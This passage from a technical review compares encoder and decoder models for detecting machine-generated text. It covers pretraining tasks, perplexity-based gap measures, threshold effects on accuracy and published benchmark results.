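This shortfall is never negative, because no model gives human text a higher average log-probability than the human distribution itself. G is therefore the part of the gap between human and machine text that the detector's scores capture. G is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits.

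In the earlier example with three possible texts, the human source produces them with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the generator with 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so D is 0.32 nats. Suppose a detector gives the third text its ideal score, log 0.25, but gives the other two a score of 0. The reweighted values are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1, so Z is 0.7, and G is 0.1 × log 0.25 − log 0.7 = 0.22. This detector captures about two thirds of the gap. It misses the rest because its score for the first text doesn't reflect that the human source produces that text more often than the generator does.

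With real text, D is unknown, but all detectors of the same generator face the same D, so the one with the larger G has captured more of it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, which makes G easy to calculate. If reweighting lowers the perplexity of a 40-token continuation from a to b, then

G = 40 × log(a/b)

### Two detectors of equal size

Deng and colleagues took openings of 120 tokens from CCNews and had the generator write the next 40. They trained a left-to-right detector and a bidirectional one, each with 203 million parameters, to tell these continuations from the real ones. The left-to-right detector had been pretrained on next-word prediction and the bidirectional one on a cloze task, both using the CCNews training text. Each detector computed its score from the average of its final vectors.

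This set-up also removes a possible handicap for the left-to-right detector, because the generator always wrote from left to right. In the accuracy comparison, a generator wrote the openings of some machine passages from right to left.

The 24-layer generator had a perplexity of 14.89 on its own. The left-to-right detector lowered it to about 13.8, which gives G = 40 × log(14.89/13.8) ≈ 3.0 nats, and the bidirectional detector to about 12.4, which gives 7.3 nats. A typical human continuation therefore became about 20 times as likely with the left-to-right detector and about 1,500 times as likely with the bidirectional one.

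The published perplexities for the other detectors allow the same calculation. The last two columns give G in nats.

| Detector | Parameters (millions) | Pretraining text | 24-layer generator | 12-layer generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 203 | CCNews | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Bidirectional | 125 | CCNews | 5.4 | 7.3 |
| Bidirectional | 125 | RoBERTa's mixture | 5.6 | 8.0 |
| Bidirectional | 203 | CCNews | 7.3 | – |
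| Bidirectional | 355 | RoBERTa's mixture | 8.2 | 9.1 |

Against the 24-layer generator, switching from a left-to-right detector to a bidirectional one of the same size adds 4.3 nats. Increasing the bidirectional detector from 125 to 203 million parameters adds about 2, and replacing the CCNews text with RoBERTa's pretraining mixture adds only 0.2. The smallest bidirectional detector captures more than the left-to-right one despite having 78 million fewer parameters.

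The encoder's advantage on news does not seem to come mainly from its size or its pretraining text. Pretraining text might matter more on other subjects, since CCNews is a large collection and the test passages were also news. Books is about 30 times smaller than CCNews, and Deng and colleagues report no bidirectional detector pretrained on Books alone.

#### Judging whole passages and judging single words

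In principle, left-to-right reading should lose nothing, because the ideal score is a sum of one term per word and no term depends on later words. Deng and colleagues trained a network with the left-to-right detector's architecture to supply such terms by adjusting the generator's probability for each next word. With the 24-layer generator, perplexity stayed at 14.89, so the network captured nothing. With the 12-layer generator, it captured 3.3 nats, compared with 4.8 for the left-to-right detector.

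Some of the difference may arise because the detectors learned from the generator's mistakes as well as human text, while the network that adjusted single words learned only from human text. Still, the result fits the idea that a detector of limited size does better by looking for signs of generation across the passage than by estimating exactly how likely a person is to write each word. These could include repeated phrases, which were common in the generator's worst continuations. A network that can compare any two parts of a passage in either direction may find such signs more easily.

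### How far the perplexity result can be trusted

The perplexities are estimates because Z is a sum over every possible continuation, and a vocabulary of 50,096 tokens gives 50,096⁴⁰ of them. Deng and colleagues estimated Z from 100,000 samples. If the samples miss rare continuations with very high scores, the estimate of Z will be too low and G will be too high. This is more likely with a detector whose scores vary widely.

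An error large enough to erase the difference between the two detectors seems unlikely. The estimate of Z for the bidirectional detector would have to be about 75 times too low on average, with no similar error for the left-to-right one. At the last token, the researchers calculated the exact value by trying the whole vocabulary, and their estimates were close to it. The upper estimates also barely changed beyond 20,000 samples.

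The two detectors also had different training settings. The left-to-right one had twice the batch size and up to twice as many steps, so too little training does not explain its worse result. However, its learning rate was six times as high and may have suited it less well. The detectors could also have differed in depth despite their equal parameter counts, and depth mattered a good deal for the generators. Bakhtin and colleagues repeat these perplexities in the longer paper, but there they refer to a description in which the bidirectional detector uses only the first position, so the readouts may not have matched after all.

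A larger G does not guarantee higher accuracy. Doubling every score changes G but not AUROC, because the ranking of passages stays the same. A detector could classify well and still have a low G because its scores are too extreme or not extreme enough. The group's results may include an example of this mismatch. In the 2019 ranking test, a bidirectional detector with 125 million parameters did clearly worse than the left-to-right one, while in the perplexity test a detector of that size and kind did clearly better. The tests also differed in training loss, sampling rule and direction of generation, so the cause of the reversal is hard to identify.

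Another check suggests that the reweighting brings text closer to human writing. Bakhtin and colleagues used a separate RoBERTa-based detector to classify the generator's text before and after reweighting with the 203-million-parameter bidirectional detector. The RoBERTa-based detector's accuracy fell from 89.9% to 82.9%. They don't report the equivalent figure for reweighting with the left-to-right detector.

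In the second check, human raters compared continuations from the 12-layer generator with reweighted ones on 333 news passages. They preferred the reweighted text in 56% of cases when the smallest bidirectional detector supplied the weights, and in 53% when the left-to-right detector did. Only the 56% preference is statistically significant, but the difference between the two percentages is small enough to be due to chance.

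Even if the perplexity result holds up fully, it doesn't show whether the cloze task contributes to the gain, because Deng and colleagues changed the attention mask and the pretraining task together. The detector's advantage might come from bidirectional attention during fine-tuning, in which case next-word pretraining could have worked just as well.

### Controlled pretraining on ordinary language tasks

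Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues separated the effect of the pretraining task from that of the attention mask, though they did not test detection. Their models all had the same architecture and trained on the same educational web text in the same order. The full pretraining runs covered about 100 billion tokens. They then fine-tuned each model on each downstream task with bidirectional attention, using six learning rates and five random seeds.

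Their whole-text classification tests ask whether a film review is positive, whether two questions mean the same thing, and whether one sentence follows from another. These are the accuracies for models with 610 million parameters, all pretrained for 42,000 steps:

| Pretraining | Film reviews (%) | Matching questions (%) | Inference (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloze only | 91.4 | 87.0 | 82.6 | 87.0 |
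| Left-to-right only | 91.1 | 84.1 | 75.5 | 83.6 |
| Left-to-right for 10,000 steps, then cloze | 92.4 | 87.3 | 83.8 | 87.9 |

Cloze pretraining scores 3.4 points higher on average, but nearly all of this gain comes from the two tasks that compare a pair of texts. On film reviews the lead is 0.3 points, within the margin of error, and it stays between 0.3 and 0.5 points at the other two model sizes. The film-review task is the closest in form to detection, but single words often reveal sentiment. The lead may therefore be small because the task needs little context, whereas detecting fluent text may need more.

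Models pretrained left to right also matched or nearly matched cloze-pretrained ones at labelling individual words, for example as names of people or places. At 610 million parameters they scored slightly higher, at 92.7 against 92.2. The choice of pretraining task might therefore make little difference to a detector that relies mostly on evidence from individual words.

#### The early lead of left-to-right pretraining

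After 5,000 steps, or about 12 billion tokens, models pretrained left to right averaged 78.6%, compared with 72.5% for models pretrained on the cloze task. The cloze models were slightly ahead by 10,000 steps and led by almost 3 points by 20,000. The early lead of the left-to-right models is consistent with the denser training signal of next-word prediction.

A short period of cloze training at the end was enough to remove the deficit. A model that spent the first three quarters of its steps on next-word prediction and the last quarter on the cloze task averaged 87.1%, as good as one trained only on the cloze task. A finished left-to-right model also improved quickly with further pretraining on the cloze task, and its average rose from 83.6% to 85.4% after 2,000 steps and to 87.8% after 12,000.

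This recovery suggests that part of the left-to-right models' deficit came from an unfamiliar attention mask. These models had never processed text with bidirectional attention before fine-tuning, which lasted at most 1,000 steps. A modest amount of cloze training let them use what they had already learned. The deficit therefore doesn't show how well a decoder would perform with its usual causal mask, the mask most researchers keep when they use GPT-2 or Qwen as a detector.

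### The Ettin pairs

*Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) compared encoders and decoders in their usual forms. The team built Ettin, a set of paired models from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The encoder and decoder in each pair have the same shape and training text, and differ only in the attention mask and the pretraining task. Most of the pairs were trained on about 2 trillion tokens, some 20 times the amount in the other study, and the largest pair on a third of that.

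On the same inference test, the encoder won at every size:

| Parameters (millions) | Encoder (%) | Decoder (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 79.5 | 77.6 |
| 32 | 83.4 | 80.4 |
| 68 | 87.0 | 83.9 |
| 150 | 89.2 | 85.6 |
| 400 | 91.3 | 88.2 |
| 1,000 | 91.8 | 89.9 |

These figures give a rough estimate of the effect of reading direction. The 150-million-parameter encoder beats the 400-million-parameter decoder but loses narrowly to the 1-billion-parameter one, so in this range a decoder needs between 2.7 and 6.7 times as many parameters to match the encoder. Among the smallest models, it needs less than twice as many.

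If detection followed the same pattern, a decoder eight times the size of an encoder, as in Pangram's comparison, should outperform it despite reading in only one direction. Jin and colleagues' decoders, which were 23 times the size of their encoders, would be even more likely to do so. These results are therefore compatible with encoders having an advantage at equal size.

OpenAI's comparison of RoBERTa with a GPT-2 of equal capacity also fits this pattern, although the two models were pretrained on different text. However, results on inference between sentences may overstate the advantage of bidirectional models in detection. In that task, a decoder has to process the first sentence before it sees the second. This problem doesn't arise in detection, where the model classifies a single passage.

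#### Why the two studies disagree about conversion

Weller and colleagues also continued pretraining each finished decoder on a version of the cloze task for 50 billion tokens. This did not improve results on the inference test. At 400 million parameters, the converted decoder scored 87.6%, compared with 88.2% for the original decoder and 91.3% for the encoder. By contrast, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues had found that a converted left-to-right model could overtake one trained only on the cloze task.

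Weller and colleagues attribute the disagreement to scale. They argue that the left-to-right models, trained on only 100 billion tokens, still benefit from learning from every token, and that this benefit fades with more data. The share of training spent on the cloze task may also matter. The longest conversion took about 50 billion tokens in both studies, which was equal to half of the original pretraining in one study and about 2.5% in the other. Weller and colleagues also had the model predict each hidden word from the vector at the previous position, which is closer to next-word prediction than the ordinary cloze task.

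The disagreement matters to someone building a detector mainly when they choose which model to start from. Converting a large existing decoder takes much less compute than pretraining a new encoder of the same size, but the Ettin results suggest that a brief conversion may bring little or no gain.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used 12 datasets for classification, word labelling, question answering and retrieval. Weller and colleagues used standard tests of language understanding, retrieval and text generation, plus a case study of gender bias. Both studies show that cloze pretraining with bidirectional attention usually gives better classifiers than left-to-right pretraining at the same size and on the same text. Neither study tests detection. Deng and colleagues' perplexities suggest that the same is true of detection, but no accuracy figure from a matched pair of models confirms it.

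### Pretraining against no pretraining

The value of pretraining itself should be easier to measure, but the Facebook, OpenAI and Grover studies all lack the necessary baseline, a copy of the encoder trained on the detection task from random weights.

*DeBERTa-Sentinel* (2026) reports a similar test, but it measures the effect of fine-tuning rather than that of reading direction, model size or pretraining data. Its detector, a fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3 encoder, was 97.5% accurate on 11,708 test passages. Without fine-tuning, the same encoder scored exactly 50%. The paper concludes that the pretrained representations are not enough for reliable detection.

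But the test removed the fine-tuning and kept the pretraining. A new classification layer starts with arbitrary weights, so it produces arbitrary labels however much the encoder has learned. A classifier would get the same F1 score of 0.667 on a balanced test set by giving every passage the same label. A fairer test of the representations would freeze the encoder and train only the last layer. When Gromadzki and colleagues did this with decoders, they classified more than 99% of tokens correctly.

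The same study gives a rough upper limit on how much pretraining could have contributed to its result. A logistic regression on word counts, with no pretraining, reached 86.3%. An encoder with random initial weights would probably learn at least as much from the labelled passages, so pretraining would account for at most about 11 points. But the encoder might overfit and do worse than the logistic regression, in which case pretraining would account for more. DeBERTa-v3 was pretrained with replaced-token detection, so even a result that isolated the effect of pretraining would not have been about the cloze task.

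In the Facebook study, pretraining may also have helped the left-to-right Transformer beat the BiLSTMs, but a Transformer might have beaten them without it.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

Jin and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers had made few direct comparisons of encoders and decoders on the same detection data. A better comparison would start with networks of one shape, pretrained on one body of text, and vary only the pretraining task and the attention mask. The cloze-pretrained encoder would serve as the reference for three others:

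| Pretraining | Attention in fine-tuning | What the difference from the cloze-pretrained encoder would measure |
|---|---|---|
| None | Bidirectional | The value of cloze pretraining |
| Left-to-right | Bidirectional | The advantage of the cloze task over next-word prediction |
| Left-to-right | Causal | The combined effect of the task and the attention mask |

Comparing the two networks with left-to-right pretraining would show the effect of the attention mask. The one with bidirectional attention would start at a disadvantage because it was pretrained with a different mask, so a further version with a short period of cloze training would be useful. All the networks should compute the score from the average over all positions.

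Researchers could measure the effect of model size by repeating the comparison with small and large versions of each network, and the effect of pretraining data by repeating it with a second corpus, as Deng and colleagues did with their smallest bidirectional detector. The human test passages should be newer than both corpora, so that no detector was pretrained on them.

The machine passages should come from several generators, including one from the same family as the decoder and others unrelated to it. If similarity to the generator matters most, as the Grover team proposed, the decoder should do best on text from its own family and lose that advantage on other text. If reading in both directions matters most, the encoder should do best on text from every generator. If size and breadth of pretraining matter most, the differences between networks of the same size should be small compared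 with the gain from a larger one.

Ten thousand test passages would measure an accuracy of 95% to within about half a point. Accuracy may vary by more than that between training runs, so each network would need to be trained with several random seeds. Varying the number of labelled examples would also help, because pretraining is likely to matter most when there are few.

Most of the computation needed for this test is already done, because Weller et al. and Gisserot-Boukhlef et al. have released all their models. Weller et al. needed about 40 days on four data-centre GPUs to pretrain a 1-billion-parameter model. Gisserot-Boukhlef et al. used about 9,000 GPU hours for 15,120 fine-tuning runs, or roughly 36 minutes per run. At that rate, testing four networks with six learning rates, five seeds and five sets of machine text would take 600 runs and about 360 GPU hours.

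## Larger encoders, more pretraining text and other pretraining tasks

The choice of encoder can matter as much as reading direction. For example, RoBERTa-Base is much better than BERT-Base at detecting Grover's articles, although both are bidirectional. Since BERT, developers have built larger encoders, pretrained them on more text and replaced the cloze task with other tasks. Detection studies have compared many of these encoders, but usually the encoders differ in several of these ways at once.

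### Larger and smaller encoders

OpenAI fine-tuned both sizes of RoBERTa, base and large, on GPT-2's text. The large model has nearly three times as many parameters, but the results don't show how much the extra size helps. Solaiman and colleagues give detailed results only for the large model, and they don't say which size reached their headline accuracy of about 95%.

The documentation OpenAI released with the code gives no accuracy for either size. According to the documentation, OpenAI trained the released detectors on a mixture of plain and nucleus samples. The detailed results come from detectors trained on one kind of sample at a time, so they don't exactly describe the released large detector.

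Two other early results favour larger encoders. In Facebook's perplexity test, the larger of two bidirectional detectors pretrained on the same text captured more of the gap between human and machine text. In the Grover study, BERT-Large was better than BERT-Base at detecting text from all three generators.

Later benchmarks included a smaller encoder instead, DistilBERT, which has 66 million parameters and half as many layers as BERT-base. Hugging Face trained it to reproduce the full model's outputs. Lekkala, Annepaka and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Detectors*, compared the two on 80,000 texts, half written by people and half by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3. On the 8,000 texts set aside for testing, DistilBERT was 99.25% accurate and BERT 98.03%. When the models also had to name the generator, DistilBERT was 92.55% accurate and BERT 92.61%.

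The larger network may have had little room for improvement because, in the same study, a classifier using only word frequencies already separated human from machine text with 98.33% accuracy.

### From BERT to RoBERTa

RoBERTa-base has the same number of layers and the same vector length as BERT-base, but its larger vocabulary (50,265 entries instead of 30,522) gives it 15 million more parameters. The main changes are in the training. RoBERTa's developers used about ten times as much text and larger batches, dropped the sentence-pair task, and chose new words to hide each time the model processed a passage.

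The Grover results aren't the only ones in RoBERTa's favour. Zhan, He and colleagues (2023), in *G3Detector*, fine-tuned the large versions of both encoders on 10,000 human and 10,000 machine translations of German sentences into English. They report these accuracies:

| Generator | BERT-large (%) | RoBERTa-large (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 76.9 | 99.9 |
| BART | 81.0 | 96.7 |
| T5 | 79.3 | 95.8 |

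These figures seem to count machine text only. RoBERTa's three scores match those of a detector that Zhan and colleagues trained on T5's text, and for that detector they list the score on human text separately, at 98.4%. They give no score on human text for BERT. If BERT's threshold favoured the label "human", BERT would have missed more machine text but wrongly flagged less human text, and the true gap between the encoders would be smaller than the one in the table.

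Lekkala and colleagues found the opposite order. Their RoBERTa was 97.05% accurate, a point below BERT and the lowest of the five encoders they tried. It detected 99.9% of the machine text, as BERT did, but wrongly flagged 5.8% of the human text, compared with BERT's 3.8%. Without an AUROC for either, it is hard to say whether RoBERTa was worse at telling the texts apart or just had a less suitable threshold.

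### Replaced-token detection

Researchers at Stanford and Google introduced replaced-token detection in 2020, with a model called ELECTRA, to get a training signal from every word instead of only the hidden ones. The method trains two networks together, a small one that fills gaps and the main encoder. With the sentence "my dog is hairy", a training step works as follows:

1. The procedure hides some of the words, for example "dog" and "hairy".
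2. The small network fills each gap by drawing a word from its own probabilities. Suppose it draws "dog" for the first gap and "old" for the second, which gives "my dog is old".
3. The main encoder processes the filled sentence and outputs, for every word, the probability that it is the original one.
4. The correct label is "replaced" for "old" and "original" for the other three words. "Dog" counts as original because the small network happened to restore the right word.

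The loss is binary cross-entropy, as in fine-tuning a detector, but summed over words. If the encoder gives the four words probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.4 of being original, the losses are 0.11, 0.22, 0.11 and 0.51, which total about 0.94. All four words contribute to the total, including the two that the procedure never hid.

The small network trains on the ordinary cloze task at the same time, so its replacements become more plausible and harder to spot. After pretraining, developers discard the small network and fine-tune the main encoder.

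DeBERTa-v3, from Microsoft, also uses replaced-token detection. It represents each token's content and relative position with separate vectors and computes attention from combinations of the two. The base version has 184 million parameters, but 98 million of them are in its vocabulary table, so the rest of the network is about the same size as BERT-base without its vocabulary table.

### Whether spotting replaced words helps a detector

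Replaced-token detection looks like good preparation for finding machine-generated text, because the encoder spends its whole pretraining looking for words that a network chose. Antoun, Mouilleron and colleagues (2023) proposed this hypothesis in *Towards a Robust Detection of Language Model Generated Text*. Antoun had helped build an earlier detector of machine-generated Arabic text from an ELECTRA model. Its developers attributed its success partly to this pretraining task and partly to its having been pretrained on the same text as the model whose output it detected.

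During pretraining, though, most of the words around a replaced word are human-written, so the encoder can look for a word that clashes with its neighbours. When a generator writes the whole passage, it fits each word to the ones before it, which leaves fewer clashes to find. The replacements in pretraining also come from a small gap-filling network, whose word choices may have little in common with ChatGPT's.

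Antoun and colleagues tested the hypothesis on HC3's human and ChatGPT answers. In English they compared RoBERTa with ELECTRA. In French they compared CamemBERT, a RoBERTa trained on French text, with CamemBERTa, which combines DeBERTa-v3's architecture with replaced-token detection. They trained each detector with five random seeds, and the table gives the mean and standard deviation of the F1 scores when the training and validation texts had the same format.

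| Encoder | Pretraining task | Question with answer | Answer alone | Single sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (English) | Cloze | 99.88 ± 0.03 | 99.86 ± 0.03 | 98.17 ± 0.1 |
| ELECTRA (English) | Replaced tokens | 99.27 ± 0.2 | 99.35 ± 0.1 | 93.60 ± 0.1 |
| CamemBERT (French) | Cloze | 98.37 ± 0.5 | 98.44 ± 0.4 | 90.27 ± 0.3 |
| CamemBERTa (French) | Replaced tokens | 98.23 ± 0.3 | 98.49 ± 0.4 | 91.18 ± 0.2 |

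The English results go against the hypothesis. RoBERTa does best in every format, and its lead is widest on single sentences, where skill at judging individual words should help most because each word carries more of the evidence. In French, the encoders score the same on whole answers, and the one trained to detect replaced tokens leads by 0.9 points on sentences.

Neither comparison isolates the pretraining task. The base version of ELECTRA was pretrained on the same Wikipedia articles and books as BERT, about a tenth the size of RoBERTa's pretraining text. If the experiment used that version, RoBERTa's extra text could have outweighed any benefit of ELECTRA's task. The French encoders differ in architecture as well as task.

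Another problem with the French data is that Antoun and colleagues made them by running the English answers through Google's translation service, so a machine chose the French words in the "human" answers too. An encoder's ability to spot machine-chosen words would therefore be of little help here.

### Five encoders on two datasets

ELECTRA is easier to compare with BERT, because the base versions are about the same size and were pretrained on the same text. Baidya and colleagues fine-tuned both in their 2026 benchmark, along with RoBERTa, DistilBERT and DeBERTa-v3. They used two datasets, HC3 and ELI5. ELI5 pairs human answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations with answers by Mistral-7B. They trained each encoder separately on each dataset and tested it on both each time.

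Machine answers tend to be longer than human ones, so a detector could score well by learning length alone. To prevent this, Baidya and colleagues matched each human answer with a machine answer whose word count was within 20% of its own. This left about 46,000 texts in HC3 and 29,000 in ELI5. They held out a fifth of these for testing.

All the encoders had one pass over the training data at the same learning rate, with a new layer on the first position's vector. DeBERTa-v3 needed different numerical precision to train stably. It also had half the batch size, and the researchers used its final weights instead of picking the best saved copy. The AUROCs are:

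| Encoder | Trained and tested on HC3 | Trained and tested on ELI5 | Trained on HC3, tested on ELI5 | Trained on ELI5, tested on HC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.9947 | 0.9943 | 0.9489 | 0.9083 |
| RoBERTa | 0.9994 | 0.9998 | 0.9741 | 0.9657 |
| ELECTRA | 0.9972 | 0.9975 | 0.9597 | 0.9318 |
| DistilBERT | 0.9968 | 0.9983 | 0.9578 | 0.9309 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.9913 | 0.9530 | 0.8762 | 0.8890 |

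RoBERTa comes first in all four columns, which fits the idea that more pretraining text helps. It may also have an advantage over BERT because it distinguishes capital letters, which people answering questions on Reddit often leave out. The BERT in this benchmark converts all text to lower case, so it can't use this evidence.

ELECTRA also beats BERT in all four columns, by between 0.003 and 0.024. This is weak evidence that pretraining on replaced-token detection helps, because DistilBERT beats BERT by almost the same margins. DistilBERT was trained to imitate BERT, has half as many layers and was never trained on replaced tokens. BERT may have done worse than usual in these runs.

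DeBERTa-v3 did worst everywhere. Of three possible causes, the different training settings are the most likely, especially since DeBERTa-v3 has done well in other studies. Its pretraining task is unlikely to be the reason, because ELECTRA shares it. Baidya and colleagues suggest that DeBERTa-v3 overfitted to the formal style of HC3, but that doesn't explain why it was also well behind when trained and tested on ELI5.

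When detectors are trained and tested on the same dataset, their scores are too close to the maximum for one encoder to beat another by much. A convolutional network with fewer than 5 million parameters and no pretraining matched RoBERTa on HC3, with an AUROC of 0.9995. It detects short word patterns, which carried over poorly to the other dataset, where its AUROC fell to 0.83 or 0.84. All five encoders scored higher there, so pretraining probably helped most on the unfamiliar data, although the networks also differ in architecture.

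About 69% of the questions in HC3 come from the same Reddit forum as those in ELI5, so moving from one dataset to the other changes the generator much more than the subject. The benchmark also tests the HC3-trained encoders on five generators that appear in neither training set.

### A good ranking with a bad threshold

Of the five encoders trained on HC3 and tested on ELI5, RoBERTa had the highest AUROC (0.974) but an accuracy of only 79.7%. DistilBERT had the highest accuracy, 88.4%.

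AUROC and accuracy can disagree because only accuracy depends on the threshold. Suppose a detector, whose higher scores indicate machine-generated text, gives three human texts scores of 0.02, 0.30 and 0.97, and three machine texts 0.990, 0.995 and 0.999. Every machine text scores above every human one, so the AUROC is 1. But a threshold of 0.5 mislabels the third human text, while a threshold of 0.98 classifies all six correctly.

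Something similar happened to RoBERTa. Within HC3, its average score for human texts was 0.064. On ELI5 it was 0.405, while machine texts still averaged 0.999. Fine-tuned detectors give most texts scores close to 0 or 1, so about two fifths of the human texts must have scored near 1. If the detector wrongly flagged 40.5% of human texts and missed almost no machine text, its accuracy would be

1 − 0.405/2 = 0.797

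which is the reported figure. Most of the wrongly flagged human texts still scored slightly lower than the machine texts, and this kept the AUROC high.

A better threshold would recover much of the loss. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width after rescaling, an AUROC of 0.974 would allow an accuracy of about 92%. But finding the right threshold requires labelled examples of the new text, which someone facing an unfamiliar generator may not have.

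DeBERTa-v3 has a more extreme form of the same problem. In the same test, human texts received an average score of 0.85 from the model, and its accuracy was 57.3% despite an AUROC of 0.876.

A detector's threshold can be badly placed even for text like its training data. Within HC3, BERT had an AUROC of 0.995 but was only 90.4% accurate, because it wrongly flagged about 19% of the human texts. The benchmark's method of selecting checkpoints may have contributed, since it used AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

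### ModernBERT and DeBERTa

ModernBERT, released in December 2024, returns to the cloze task. Its developers pretrained it on 2 trillion tokens and updated BERT's architecture so that it runs faster and accepts up to 8,192 tokens, 16 times as many as BERT or RoBERTa. The base version has 150 million parameters.

In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) wanted a detector that could help keep machine text out of the training data for new language models. They fine-tuned three encoders on MAGE, a collection of ten kinds of text with machine versions from 27 generators. They tested the encoders on text similar to the training data and on a harder set with four new kinds of text and GPT-4 as the generator.

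| Encoder | Familiar text, AUROC | Familiar text, accuracy (%) | New text, AUROC | New text, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.982 | 94.0 | 0.846 | 80.6 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.971 | 95.4 | 0.817 | 81.2 |
| ModernBERT | 0.986 | 94.8 | 0.943 | 86.1 |

On familiar text, the three models perform similarly, though DeBERTa-v3 has the highest accuracy and the lowest AUROC. On new text, ModernBERT is clearly ahead, with an AUROC almost 0.10 higher than RoBERTa's. The harder set has 1,562 texts, so this lead is far larger than the choice of test texts could explain.

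Drayson and colleagues chose each threshold on validation data instead of using 0.5. For ModernBERT, the best threshold was 0.87, because 71% of the training texts were machine-written, which biased the detector towards that label.

ModernBERT's lead may come from its larger body of pretraining text or from its ability to read longer passages. MAGE's creators had already reached an AUROC of 0.94 on the new text with Longformer, a version of RoBERTa adapted to accept 4,096 tokens. Longformer matched ModernBERT without 2 trillion tokens of new pretraining, but different teams trained the two models with different settings, so the comparison is only suggestive. Limiting ModernBERT to the first 512 tokens of each passage would show how much the length matters.

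Lekkala and colleagues also found that ModernBERT did better than DeBERTa-v3. It scored 99.45% against 98.37% at separating human from machine text, and 94.57% against 92.66% at naming the generator. But its lead over DistilBERT on the first task was 0.2 points, or about 16 texts out of 8,000, which is within the range of chance.

### Rankings from single runs

Drayson et al. used one fixed random seed for every encoder. Baidya et al. and Lekkala et al. report a single score per encoder for each test, with no spread over repeated runs.

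The five seeds in the study by Antoun and colleagues give some idea of the missing spread. When training and validation texts had the same format, scores for the English encoders varied by 0.2 points or less, so even small differences between encoders were repeatable. When the formats differed, the scores varied much more. RoBERTa trained on single sentences and tested on questions with answers had an average F1 of 71.1, with a standard deviation of 19.4 points, while ELECTRA scored 93.6. When the encoders were trained on whole answers and tested on single sentences, RoBERTa scored 66.9 and ELECTRA 43.8.

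Some of this variation probably comes from the threshold, because F1 depends on it. AUROC may be steadier from run to run, but Antoun and colleagues don't report it. An AUROC difference of one or two hundredths on unfamiliar text, like those between BERT, ELECTRA and DistilBERT in the 2026 benchmark, is therefore a weak reason to prefer one encoder over another.

A smaller test in the same benchmark shows how easily the order changes. Before testing rewritten text, Baidya and colleagues ran the HC3-trained encoders on 200 human and 200 unaltered machine texts from ELI5. ELECTRA had an AUROC of 0.954, BERT 0.953, DistilBERT 0.946 and RoBERTa 0.944, so RoBERTa fell from first place to fourth. DeBERTa-v3 dropped from 0.876 to 0.525, although its average scores for human and machine text hardly changed. Nearly all its scores were close to 1, so its AUROC depended on differences small enough for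 rounding to erase.

RoBERTa's ranking is no more stable across studies. It ranks first on the full 2026 benchmark, but it was the least accurate of the five encoders Lekkala and colleagues tested at separating human from machine text, whether or not the text was deliberately disguised. With standard fine-tuning, it was also the least accurate at identifying the generator. ModernBERT's lead on MAGE's new text is much larger than most of these differences and is the most likely to be replicated, but it also comes from only one training run per encoder.

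## What the detectors respond to

A detector might recognise machine text by its departures from human writing or by patterns specific to a particular generator. An encoder learns a good deal about human writing from cloze pretraining, but if it has never processed a generator's text, it has to learn that generator's patterns from labelled examples. If detectors rely mainly on such patterns, pretraining can help only indirectly, by giving the encoder features that make them easy to find.

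### Damaged human text looks more human

Bakhtin and colleagues at Facebook tested whether a detector would rate human passages from Wikipedia as less human after they were damaged, as it should if it relied on knowledge of human writing. They replaced a word or swapped two neighbouring words, and repeated this at each position from 1 to 160. The detector rated the damaged passages as more human whatever the type of damage, while the language model assigned them lower probabilities. The detector also rated blocks of random text as more human than real text.

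Damage affected the score only near the two ends of a passage. In training, the machine-written part was always the first or last 20 or 40 tokens, so people had written the middle 80 tokens of every passage. The detector had therefore learned to use the position of text in the passage as well as its features.

The researchers don't name the detector in this test. It was probably the left-to-right Transformer, which they used for their worked examples, since they give no Wikipedia results for the encoder based on RoBERTa. The encoder was trained on the same kind of passages with the same loss, so it may well behave similarly, but the researchers don't report this test for it.

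In one worked example, the generator had continued an article about the actor Robert Boulter. The researchers used the detector's gradient to choose five words whose replacement would make the continuation look more human. The edited text included the phrase "After Health with a degree in edited". The detector's score (higher means more human) rose from −0.77 to 0.00, while the passage's perplexity rose from 21 to 117.

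Five replacements in the real article had the opposite effect, lowering its score from −0.25 to −0.78. Perplexity rose there too, so the detector doesn't treat every improbable word as a sign of human writing. The most effective single replacement, which changed a theatre's location from Plymouth to London, lowered the score to −0.47 and the perplexity from 78 to 62. London is the more predictable word, so a generator would be more likely to choose it.

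### Why training allows this

The training loss treats human and machine text symmetrically, so a detector can reduce the loss by learning the patterns in either. Bakhtin and colleagues argue that generated text has a much simpler structure than human text and so is easier to learn. On their account, the detector learns what text from the generator it was trained on looks like and labels everything else human.

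The loss is also the reason the score for random text can be far off. A passage x influences training in proportion to P_H(x) + P_M(x), the sum of its probabilities under the human and machine sources. Neither source produces random strings, so training never corrects the detector's score for them. A detector could be almost perfect on human and machine text and still give random text any score. This did little harm in the Facebook study, because the researchers used the detector to correct a generator that already gave garbled text a very low probability.

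Even an ideal detector might give the same result for damaged passages. The 2019 version of the study describes top-10 sampling, and a generator limited to its ten most likely words would almost never produce a randomly chosen replacement, so the damage would be evidence of a human writer.

Bakhtin and colleagues provide a little direct evidence about a bidirectional detector. They used the scores of their smallest one to adjust the generator's next-word probabilities in three places where the generator tended to repeat itself. After "legally binding and", the adjustment reduced the probability of "binding" from 0.39 to 0.18 and of "legally" from 0.33 to 0.17. It also lowered the probability of the repeated word in the other two examples. The researchers picked the examples for their repetitions and approximated the probabilities, so the results only illustrate that repetition is one trace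 such a detector can use.

### Detectors for three sampling rules

The patterns in a generator's text depend partly on how it chooses words. Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues studied this in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (2019), using the 774-million-parameter GPT-2. They collected about 250,000 training texts for each of three methods: plain sampling, top-40 sampling and nucleus sampling with p = 0.96. The human texts came from the same kind of web pages as GPT-2's training data, so detectors could not identify the machine text by a difference in subject or style.

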